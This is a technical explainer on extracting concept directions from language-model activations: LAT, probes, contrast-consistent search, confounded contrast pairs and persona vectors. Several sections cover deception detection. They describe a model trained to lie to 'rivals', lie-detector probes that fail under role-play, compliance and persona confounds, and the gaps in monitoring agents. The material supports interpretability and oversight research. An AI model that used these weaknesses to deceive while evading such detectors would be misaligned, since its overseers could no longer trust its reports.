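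A new scenario then goes through the same template, and its activation at the same token and layer gets a score:

score = Rep(M, x)ᵀ v

This is the dot product again, in matrix notation. Zou and colleagues first normalize the new activation with values saved from fitting the PCA. Their appendix doesn't define this step, but Floyed's code subtracts a saved average. Subtracting it shifts every score by the same amount, which can change whether a score passes a fixed threshold but not how two scenarios rank.

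The order within the pairs matters too. If the more pleasant scenario always came first, the average difference would point toward pleasantness, and PCA would subtract it. The formula for functions therefore flips the sign of every other difference. bamdad's *Two bugs in repeng* describes a related failure in the library that accompanies the vgel.me post.

Zou and colleagues found that PCA on paired differences gives a better direction than PCA on the activations themselves. This makes sense for closely matched pairs like the apple and the Tide pod, where most of the wording is the same and its contribution cancels out. Freire and colleagues also found that pairing helped a little on average, but they call this a low-confidence conclusion.

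The pairs don't have to be matched. Zou and colleagues write that random pairs often work well enough, even though two random scenarios may have nothing in common and little will cancel out. Random pairs presumably work mainly because the template makes happiness a prominent part of every activation. For power, their reading vectors generalized better when they used the dataset's rankings to pair scenarios with very different amounts of power.

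### Small samples

Zou and colleagues typically use between 5 and 128 pairs, far fewer than the 5,120 numbers in an activation of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They acknowledge that, with so few pairs, a small fraction of runs can be much less accurate than the reported average. This happens when the sampled texts also differ superficially and the first principal component captures that difference.

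A dataset might contain only five pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair much longer than the other. If length affects the activations more than correctness does, the reading vector will mostly measure length. PCA returns the direction with the most variation, whatever that variation represents, so its output won't show the problem. Such coincidences tend to be rarer with more pairs, but adding pairs doesn't help if the whole dataset has the same flaw.

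The paper averages its results over 10 or 15 runs with different samples, so the averages don't show how poorly a single run can do. When Zou and colleagues took the 13B model's stimuli from ARC-Challenge and tested on TruthfulQA, accuracy averaged 49.6% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Someone who extracts a single vector could easily get an accuracy several points below the average. Repeating the extraction on a few different samples takes little compute and shows how much the result depends on which sample was drawn.

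### Is it really unsupervised?

Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because PCA finds the direction without labels. They then use labels to set the direction's sign and choose the layer. In the TruthfulQA experiment with ARC-Challenge stimuli, they used 25 labelled examples for both.

The 13B model has 40 layers, so choosing a layer and a sign means picking one of 80 options, while training a probe on the same model means setting more than 5,000 weights. Choosing among so few options is much less likely to fit the labels by accident, so the method could fairly be called "lightly supervised."

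But 25 examples are not many for choosing among 40 layers. If a layer's true accuracy is 60%, its measured accuracy on 25 examples has a standard error of about 10 points, so a layer may look best by chance. Zou and colleagues report that, with the ARC-Challenge stimuli, the layer that looked best on the validation examples scored 49.6% on TruthfulQA in the 13B model, while the layer that did best on TruthfulQA itself scored 55.5%. When they used only six question-and-answer examples, for both extraction and validation, the scores were 54.2% and 64.2%. The higher scores show how much a better choice of layer could gain, but a user should not expect to reach them, because identifying those layers requires the test results.

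People also supply information before the calculation starts. Freire and colleagues point out that their own use of PCA benefits from this kind of supervision, because someone chose the dataset's contents to isolate a concept. In the utility data, crowdworkers wrote pairs that differ in pleasantness, and other workers helped remove the ambiguous ones. The pairs still reflect those choices even without the ranking. With the function template, the researcher also knows which instruction produced each activation, which serves as a label.

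Later methods reduce the need for labels further. In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans extract a vector for gender using probability weighting instead of labelled data, though a person still has to decide to look for gender. Bartoszcze and colleagues use the name LAT more broadly, allowing a trained probe to replace PCA in the last step, so work described as LAT may have used labels throughout.

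### Scanning a whole reply

The method described so far gives each text one score. To follow a function such as honesty through a reply, Zou and colleagues compute a score for every token at every layer. They plot these scores as a colored grid, which they call a LAT scan, with tokens along one axis and layers along the other. Each layer has its own reading vector, which is the same for every token.

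Two of the paper's scans cover the first 40 tokens of replies by Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model from 2023. In one reply, the model says it would admit to a teacher that it copied a friend's homework. In the other, the user has told the model that it killed a person and doesn't want to get caught, and the model says it would claim self-defense. The second scan shows clearly more activity in the dishonest direction. But the replies also differ in subject, so this comparison alone can't rule out that some of that activity is related to killing.

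The most reliable way to read a scan is to follow one layer across the tokens, because all the scores in that row come from the same vector. Comparing two layers is harder, since activations can be much larger in one than in the other. A strong color that appears at the same token in many neighboring layers is more convincing than a single bright block. Each block reflects only the text up to that token, so a false statement may not stand out until the word that makes it false.

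To simplify the scan, Zou and colleagues add up the scores from the middle 20 layers, where reading works best, to get one number per token. They reverse the sign of the honesty score so that a high number suggests dishonesty. The number can also be high in an honest reply. In one example, it rose at the words "say that I did better" while the model was explaining why it would not lie about a grade. A high score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model is lying without reading the surrounding words.

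## How does contrastive reading differ from training a probe?

A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of a text or image from a network's activations. Researchers have argued for years about what a successful probe proves, and most of those arguments apply to reading vectors too.

### The classical probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the standard procedure for image classifiers. They ran labelled images through a network, recorded the activations at each layer, and trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the label. The network's own weights stayed fixed. For an activation h, the classifier computes

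prediction = softmax(Wh + b)

A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b) from an activation h. W has one row of weights and b has one constant for each possible label, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Each row of W is a direction, and the probe takes its dot product with h, just as scoring with a reading vector does. But training picks the probe's directions to best predict the labels.

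In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, a linear probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, and one near the end of the network was wrong 31% of the time. A layer can't contain information about the photograph that was missing from the layers before it, so the improvement means that deeper layers contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can use.

A probe can do well on activations from an untrained network. In a digit-recognition network that Alain and Bengio had not yet trained, the first layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. This result suggests some caution about their comparison of probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many points at once.

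### Did the probe learn the task itself?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) viewed a probe's results as depending on the probe's own ability to learn as well as on the representations it reads. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. To measure how much a probe could achieve by memorizing, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its *selectivity*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, uses the same definition.

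| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with far fewer free weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could memorize almost any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, so the probe can rely on the word's usual tag.

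*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control, so a lookup table is the best solution to the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags even though the paper's other tests ranked it as highly selective. It seems fairest to treat accuracy on a control task as an estimate of how much a probe could have memorized, which may be more than it did memorize.

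A control can still be useful if it accounts for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

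### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a highly selective probe shows only that a property is *decodable*, meaning a classifier can recover it from the activations. Later layers may not use it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) treats this as part of the long-standing problem that an accurate probe may not measure the property it is named for. It cites Hewitt and Liang, as well as Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

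In Jayabahu's experiments, for example, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. A probe could read the true value perfectly even when the model was about to lie, but adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Steering a Qwen model more strongly raised the share of truthful answers to 57% when the true value was 1. That doesn't show that Qwen normally uses this direction, because Jayabahu added the same vector every time, which may have just favored the answer "1".

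### Where the methods differ

| | Classical probe | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | One for every training example | A few, to set the sign and choose the layer |
| Prompt | Usually the plain text | A template that makes the model consider the concept or act it out |
| Training data | Often thousands of examples; nearly 40,000 sentences for Hewitt and Liang | Typically 5 to 128 pairs |
| What the labels determine, in a 13B Llama 2 model | More than 5,000 weights | One of 80 combinations of layer and sign |
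| What a success shows | Some direction separates the labels | One of the largest differences between the activations matches the concept |

The last row matters most when a method fails. A probe can use labels to find a direction that accounts for very little of the variation in the activations, which PCA would miss. LAT can therefore fail even when the concept is represented, and a probe is the better tool for checking. If LAT succeeds, the concept must be fairly prominent, at least under that template.

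### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that falls between contrastive reading and probing. CCS trains a classifier, as probing does, but replaces the labels with the logical rule that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong.

The researcher writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), then runs the model on both versions and saves an activation from each. The most obvious difference between the versions is the final word, which has nothing to do with truth. To remove its effect, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". If "Yes" were always the right answer, this subtraction would also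 remove the difference between true and false answers.

A linear classifier then converts each adjusted activation h into a probability that the statement is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · h + b)

Here θ is a direction, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the θ and b that make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

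The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which rewards a confident choice.

| p("Yes" is true) | p("No" is true) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier could get a perfect loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement if the second term were missing, or by labeling every statement false if the first were missing. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For the first row, that gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

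The side read as "Yes" may instead mean "No", because swapping true and false everywhere gives the same loss. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test set and reported the better one, which is a small use of labels. They also describe a way to avoid using labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false, and the side it falls on is the false side.

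Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for favoring one option) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put nonsense before the question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a model can still represent the correct answer when its output is wrong, although correct statements in the same place had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the extra text itself rather than from its being false.

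The loss contains no term for truth, so any property that exactly one of the two answers has can satisfy it. For instance, if each prompt includes a student's guess, "the answer the student gave" satisfies the loss as well as "the right answer" does. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

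### LAT against contrast-consistent search

Zou and colleagues compared LAT with CCS on six of the ten datasets, using DeBERTa, an encoder model.

| Task | CCS | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 61% | 90% |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 82% | 90% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 67% | 77% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 68% | 70% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 52% | 70% |
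| Story Cloze (choosing a story's ending) | 86% | 97% |
| Average | 69% | 82% |

LAT's large lead over CCS, 13 points, did not come from a controlled comparison. Zou and colleagues took the CCS figures from the earlier paper, where Burns and colleagues had averaged over about nine prompts per dataset and read activations from the last token in the last layer. For LAT, Zou and colleagues used a separate template for each task and read activations from the concept word. The table also leaves out the four datasets on sentiment and topic. If both papers refer to the same runs, the ten-dataset average of 78.5% implies that CCS scored about 92% on those four, which left LAT little room to improve.

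PCA probably doesn't explain LAT's lead over CCS. Burns and colleagues had already tried the first principal component of the differences within pairs, which is nearly the same calculation as LAT's last step. On DeBERTa it scored 77.0%, slightly below CCS. The template, token and layer are likelier causes. Running both methods on the same activations would show whether they explain the lead.

### The same classifier with different data

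The two approaches have since become harder to tell apart. Many detectors from 2025 and 2026 use contrasting prompts, as LAT does, and then train logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the labelled activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built deception probes this way in 2025, using honest and deceptive instructions. Bartoszcze and colleagues would count such a detector as LAT, while others call it a probe.

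The choice of training data now seems to matter more than whether a method is called contrastive reading or probing. Jayabahu reports that Natarajan and colleagues compared about 2,000 deception probes in 2026 and attributed 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC to the pair of system prompts used to produce the training data.

Jayabahu's game shows how extreme the effect can be. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The same kind of classifier, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give always match, so a probe can fit the labels by tracking either one. With rivals they are opposites, so the first probe's score of 0.006 for truth is equivalent to 0.994 for the expected answer. The second probe also had about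 twice as many training examples, so the contrast may not account for the whole gain.

Testing on more conversations with allies would not have revealed the problem. In a Llama model, Jayabahu found two probes that both classified new conversations with allies perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on conversations with rivals.

### Does contrastive reading escape the objections?

LAT with PCA largely avoids the memorization problem because it uses the labels only to choose the direction's sign and the layer. Contrasting prompts alone don't prevent memorization. A hundred pairs give 200 activations, and in a 5,120-dimensional space a linear classifier can nearly always separate 200 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. A detector that trains logistic regression on contrastive pairs therefore needs the same controls as any other probe.

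LAT's template raises a different difficulty. Burns and colleagues point out that CCS can only work if the model can judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it. The template helps with the second condition by asking the model to make the judgment. But a success then shows only that the model can judge happiness when asked, not whether it does so otherwise. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to monitor an AI agent at work, because nobody adds a question about honesty to each line the agent writes.

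Like probing, contrastive reading faces the objection that a model may not use what a classifier can decode. Burns and colleagues explain why the size of a difference between two sets of activations is a poor guide to whether it matters to the model. If someone stretched the activations tenfold along one direction and shrank the weights that read it by the same factor, the network would behave the same, but PCA might well return a different direction.

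## How should contrastive prompts be built, and what else do they capture?

In an ideal contrastive pair, the two texts differ only in the concept of interest, so any difference between their activations must come from that concept. Real pairs nearly always differ in other ways too. The differences listed in *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) are length, syntax, shared wording, answer format and task framing. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a prompt for a professional email about the quarter's performance with one for a text message to a friend about it. The resulting direction may represent formality, but it may also represent the difference between emails and text messages, or between colleagues and friends.

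The linear assumption makes the problem precise. Suppose each activation is a sum of one vector per property, and property j occurs in a share pⱼ⁺ of the positive texts and pⱼ⁻ of the negative ones. If all the positive texts have the concept and none of the negative ones do, the mean difference is

v = c + (p₁⁺ − p₁⁻)c₁ + (p₂⁺ − p₂⁻)c₂ + …

where c is the concept's own vector. If 90% of the formal texts are emails and 10% of the informal ones are, the email vector enters with a weight of 0.8. If emails make up half of each set, it drops out, even if no single pair is well matched. A mean difference therefore needs balance across the whole set more than it needs perfect pairs. LAT's principal component analysis is less forgiving, because a difference that changes sign at random from pair to pair cancels in the average but still counts as variation.

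Badly matched pairs can also distort the choice of layer. Henry (2026) warns in *Geometric Evolution Maps* that the layer where a probe works best may simply be the one where the paired sentences differ most in surface form.

### Ways to build a contrast

| Design | Example | Held fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sentence pair | Krasnodar is in Russia / in South Africa | Grammar, topic, most of the wording | How likely each text is |
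| Opposite instructions | Be honest / be untruthful, then the same fact | The text after the instruction | The instruction itself |
| Model-written pair | A cunning reply / a guileless reply | The question | Length, vocabulary, tone |
| Random pair | Any two scenarios from a dataset | The template | Everything else |
| Concept minus baseline | "Jupiter" minus an average over 100 words | The template | Whatever makes Jupiter unlike a typical word |

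Minimal pairs work well for facts, because changing one word can make a sentence false. They are harder to write for the meaning of a word such as "bank", which has no natural opposite. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write lists of clues instead. "Money, finance, teller, account" points to a bank, while "money, finance, bonds, reserve" points to a treasury. Both lists include "money" and "finance", which keeps them on the same topic.

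About 130 of the 500 pairs of lists generated for each pair of words survived four filters. The first removed pairs whose clues gave away the answer or whose lengths differed by more than two tokens. In the second, GPT-4o checked the rest for balance and relevance. The third required a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of list with an AUROC of at least 0.70, and the fourth removed near-duplicates. The classifier filter doesn't protect against confounds, because lists that differed in some irrelevant way would pass it easily.

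Using opposite instructions keeps the text matched, but the instructions themselves become a confound. In Zou and colleagues' honesty data, the statements after both instructions are true, so the model never produces a false statement. Jayabahu ran a control in which the inserted replies gave no answer, and so could not be lies, but probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

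When the model writes its own replies, the label "told to deceive" may also be a poor stand-in for "lied". If the model lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree at the rate

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

when both instructions are equally common. A model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive would give agreement of only 77.5%.

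Pairing texts at random, rather than matching them by content, doesn't change the mean difference, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages. The pairing matters only for PCA, which relies on shared content cancelling within each pair.

A researcher can also contrast a prompt with a control instead of an opposite. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made an "all caps" vector from one prompt in capital letters and one control prompt. When he added it to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting. The vector evidently captured some of what capitals convey as well as how they look.

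For single words, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, adapted another of Lindsey's methods, which subtracts an average over 100 unrelated words, from "gondola" to "knowledge":

concept vector = activation for the word − average activation for the baseline words

One reason to compare a word with an average word is to keep the wording of contrastive prompts from affecting the result. But "Jupiter" differs from an average word in being a planet, a proper noun and a Roman god, so its vector may reflect all three.

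### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the writing of contrasts in 2025 with *persona vectors*, which represent character traits such as sycophancy. Several groups have since reused the pipeline with small changes. It usually works like this:

1. A researcher names and describes a trait. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, which encourage or discourage the trait, along with a scoring rubric and questions likely to bring the trait out.
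2. The model under study answers each question under both kinds of prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait.
3. A second model, the judge, scores every reply for the trait from 0 to 100. *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps replies to encouraging prompts that score above 50 and replies to discouraging prompts that score below 50.
4. The researcher records the activations at every layer and averages them over the tokens of each reply.
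5. At each layer, the persona vector is the average over the kept positive replies minus the average over the kept negative ones.

This scales easily because so little of it needs a person. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic". *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used 240 questions, ranging from ethics to technical explanations, so that no single subject would dominate the activations.

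The judge checks that the trait is present but doesn't ensure that the replies are otherwise alike. If acerbic replies also tend to be shorter, the vector will partly measure length. The judge also makes mistakes. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), the judge agreed with human annotators on 73% of replies, close to the 76% agreement among the annotators themselves. That study uses the judge as a coarse filter, keeping only replies that score above 70 or below 30.

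The pipeline doesn't seem to need a strong model to write the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) used a very small Qwen model for this and steered a Llama model with the resulting vectors. Steering with them averaged 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 8.39 for prompting the model. But a vector that mixes a trait with whatever usually accompanies it could steer just as well, so this is weak evidence that the vectors capture only the intended trait.

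### The most prominent difference wins

Without labels, a method can rely on little except how prominent a difference is. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by deliberately adding distractions to the data. They tested contrast-consistent search, PCA on paired differences and a clustering method, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In the basic task, each pair repeats a film review, once with the label "positive" and once with "negative", and the method must identify the correct label.

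The first experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts in each pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA, clustering and many runs of contrast-consistent search sorted the reviews by the added word instead. This is surprising because both texts in a pair ended with the same word, so subtraction should have cancelled it. The activations presumably contained some interaction between the word and the label, which a plain sum of concept vectors leaves out.

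A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert everyone copied. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods hadn't necessarily found a representation of her beliefs. The direction might only reflect whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

In a third experiment, Alice never stated her opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent search runs predicted Alice's wrong answer, though the runs differed only in their random starting values. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate.

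Ordinary changes in wording also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally improved accuracy, although a detector of the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on that instruction.

The student's guess in the earlier example was one property that satisfies the loss without being truth, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of a question can do so. For example, h could be 1 if the text ends in "Banana" and 0 if it doesn't. A classifier that sets p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. They note that training won't necessarily find such a classifier. Which classifier it finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure.

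LAT has the same weakness, since it also relies on PCA. A classifier trained with full labels did well in all of Farquhar's experiments. In the first two, the distractions were random with respect to the right answer, so they did not help the classifier predict the labels.

### When two labels never disagree

Full labels don't help if a distracting feature matches them on every example, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. In Jayabahu's conversations with allies, the true value is always the prescribed answer, so training a "truth probe" on them is the same calculation as training a "prescribed-answer probe".

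With rivals the two labels are opposites, so for any probe trained only on allies

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

This holds at every layer of every model, whatever the model represents. It matters because a truth probe that scores below 0.5 on a deceptive model may just be following the prescribed answer. Jayabahu claims only that a low score can't show whether the model has hidden or lost the truth, not that this explains the failures other researchers have reported.

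Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will follow. Two of the models in the study learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret, but their ally-trained probes still tracked the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Retraining a probe for each condition can create misleading differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 versions of its instructions. Probes retrained on allies for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 when tested on rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Someone who saw only the retrained probes' results might have concluded that some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth.

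### Lie detectors and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for similar problems in eight published probes. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They then collected 1,486 questions on which the persona and an ordinary assistant disagree. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each question in both roles, for a total of 8,916 responses. A language model filtered the answers, and the first author checked those that remained.

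Under one definition, an answer is a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is motivated by safety, since a false answer can mislead a user whatever the reason for it. A researcher who cares about the intent to deceive might reasonably say that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying, and wouldn't consider a probe broken for tracking the persona's beliefs.

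In the basic test, true answers follow the assistant prompt and false ones follow a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The *shared-persona test* puts both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist's and the assistant's answers about whether the Moon landing was staged both follow "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist," and the probe has to tell them apart.

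Three further datasets set truth against a likely confound:

- **Likelihood:** The model sees 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points for false answers and in which nearly every answer is false. By the next question, the false answer is the more probable one.
- **Persona belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
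- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys the instruction. Other examples demand round brackets.

The earlier probes come from Zou, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Alan Cooney, Chris Cundy, Monte MacDiarmid and their colleagues, and from work by Samuel Marks and Lennart Bürger, whose probe appears in two versions. The table gives AUROCs for Llama, where a score near 0 means the probe ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones.

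| Probe | Contrast in its training data | Basic test | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou | Honest or untruthful instruction, same facts | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | Nearly the same data, labelled classifier | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | Characters who are honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
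| Goldowsky-Dill, self-description | "Are you being deceptive?" Yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Marks/Bürger, plain text | True or false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger, chat | The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Cooney | Answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy | True or false reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
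| MacDiarmid | "Are you a helpful AI?" Yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| von Klinski | Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three confound tests on Llama. On the compliance test, the Zou probe almost always scored a wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest than a correct answer in the wrong ones. Goldowsky-Dill's self-description probe was the only earlier probe to pass that test, but its scores on the persona-belief test were completely reversed.

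Neither the Zou probe nor Goldowsky-Dill's version, which used almost the same training data, reliably detects truth under role-play. On the shared-persona test, the Zou probe scored 0.824 on Llama, 0.201 on Gemma 3 and 0.547 on Gemma 4. It did much better than Goldowsky-Dill's version on Llama but worse on both Gemma models.

The shared-persona test places an answer after a prompt that didn't produce it, which might make any probe unreliable. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. Seven of the nine earlier versions did better there than after the persona prompt, with Cooney's rising from 0.328 to 0.991, so misplaced text alone can't explain the failures. The Zou probe instead dropped to 0.602, so part of its high score on the basic test probably came from the difference between the prompts.

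### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to add training examples in which the concept and the confound disagree. Von Klinski and colleagues took the chat version of the Marks/Bürger probe and added examples with an instruction to always answer "No", followed by a question such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labelled "Yes" as honest and "No" as deceptive. The AUROC rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test and from 0.885 to 0.976 on the shared-persona test. The added examples also introduced a new topic, chemical symbols, but a version without it did just as well.

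They acknowledge that the perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because they designed the training data with that confound in mind. The shared-persona result is better evidence, although the truth also conflicts with the prompt in that test. The new probe was the only one to score at least 0.900 on both persona tests in all three models. It did worst on fictional worlds, scoring only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3.

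Jayabahu's probes also improved once their training data included rivals as well as allies. Bürger and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2024. A truth direction derived from affirmative statements alone also captured whether a sentence was affirmative or negated, and adding negated statements separated the two. Some of these datasets are hard to build because they need labelled examples of deception, which nobody may have for a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving.

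There is less evidence that varying the templates helps. In theory it should, because wording that appears equally on both sides cancels out in the mean difference, but Farquhar and colleagues found that using several templates didn't systematically improve their methods. In a harder version of Jayabahu's game, where the model had to work out the secret value, a probe trained on two templates reached 0.93 to 0.98 on two others in the later layers. All four templates required the same kind of comparison, so this is only weak evidence about how a probe would do on more varied text.

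Another approach removes variation that also occurs in neutral text. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, subtract the average activation over a general collection of documents. When they search for similar activations, they also remove the directions along which those documents vary most. Subtracting an average m does nothing for a contrastive pair, because it cancels:

(h⁺ − m) − (h⁻ − m) = h⁺ − h⁻

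Removing whole directions can change the result. It would help if a confound such as length lay along one of them, but it could also remove part of the concept. Balasubramanian and Feizi's full system detected concepts well, but they didn't measure how much the subtraction contributed. The system also uses an AI agent to write counterexamples that resemble the positive texts but lack the concept.

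Whatever the training data, a researcher can test a finished vector on examples that reverse a suspected correlation. If dishonest replies were usually longer in training, the test should contain short dishonest replies and long honest ones. Von Klinski and colleagues needed only 200 to 400 examples per confound. But such a test covers only the confounds someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of their confound tests but 0.171 on the shared-persona test.

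## Which calculation turns activations into a direction?

To get one direction from the activations for contrasting texts, a researcher has to choose a calculation. Zou and colleagues mainly use PCA on paired differences, but they also list K-means clustering, trained linear probes and the difference between two averages. Given the same activations, these methods can return nearly perpendicular directions. The right choice depends on the purpose, because the direction that best separates two classes can work poorly for steering.

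### Five formulas

Let hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ be the positive and negative activations in pair i, and let dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ be their difference.

The **mean difference** is the average positive activation minus the average negative one:

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

For paired data this equals the average of the dᵢ. Of all possible vectors v, it makes this sum as small as possible:

‖d₁ − v‖² + ‖d₂ − v‖² + … + ‖dₙ − v‖²

Adding δ to every negative activation brings the activations as close to their positive partners, in squared distance, as adding any one vector can.

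**PCA on differences**, as in LAT, subtracts the average difference d̄ and finds the arrow v of length one that maximizes

((d₁ − d̄) · v)² + … + ((dₙ − d̄) · v)²

**Two-cluster K-means** ignores the pairing as well as the labels. It splits all the activations into groups G₁ and G₂, with averages m₁ and m₂, so as to minimize

(sum over G₁ of ‖h − m₁‖²) + (sum over G₂ of ‖h − m₂‖²)

The direction is m₁ − m₂. If the two groups happen to be the positive and negative examples, this is the mean difference, though possibly with the opposite sign.

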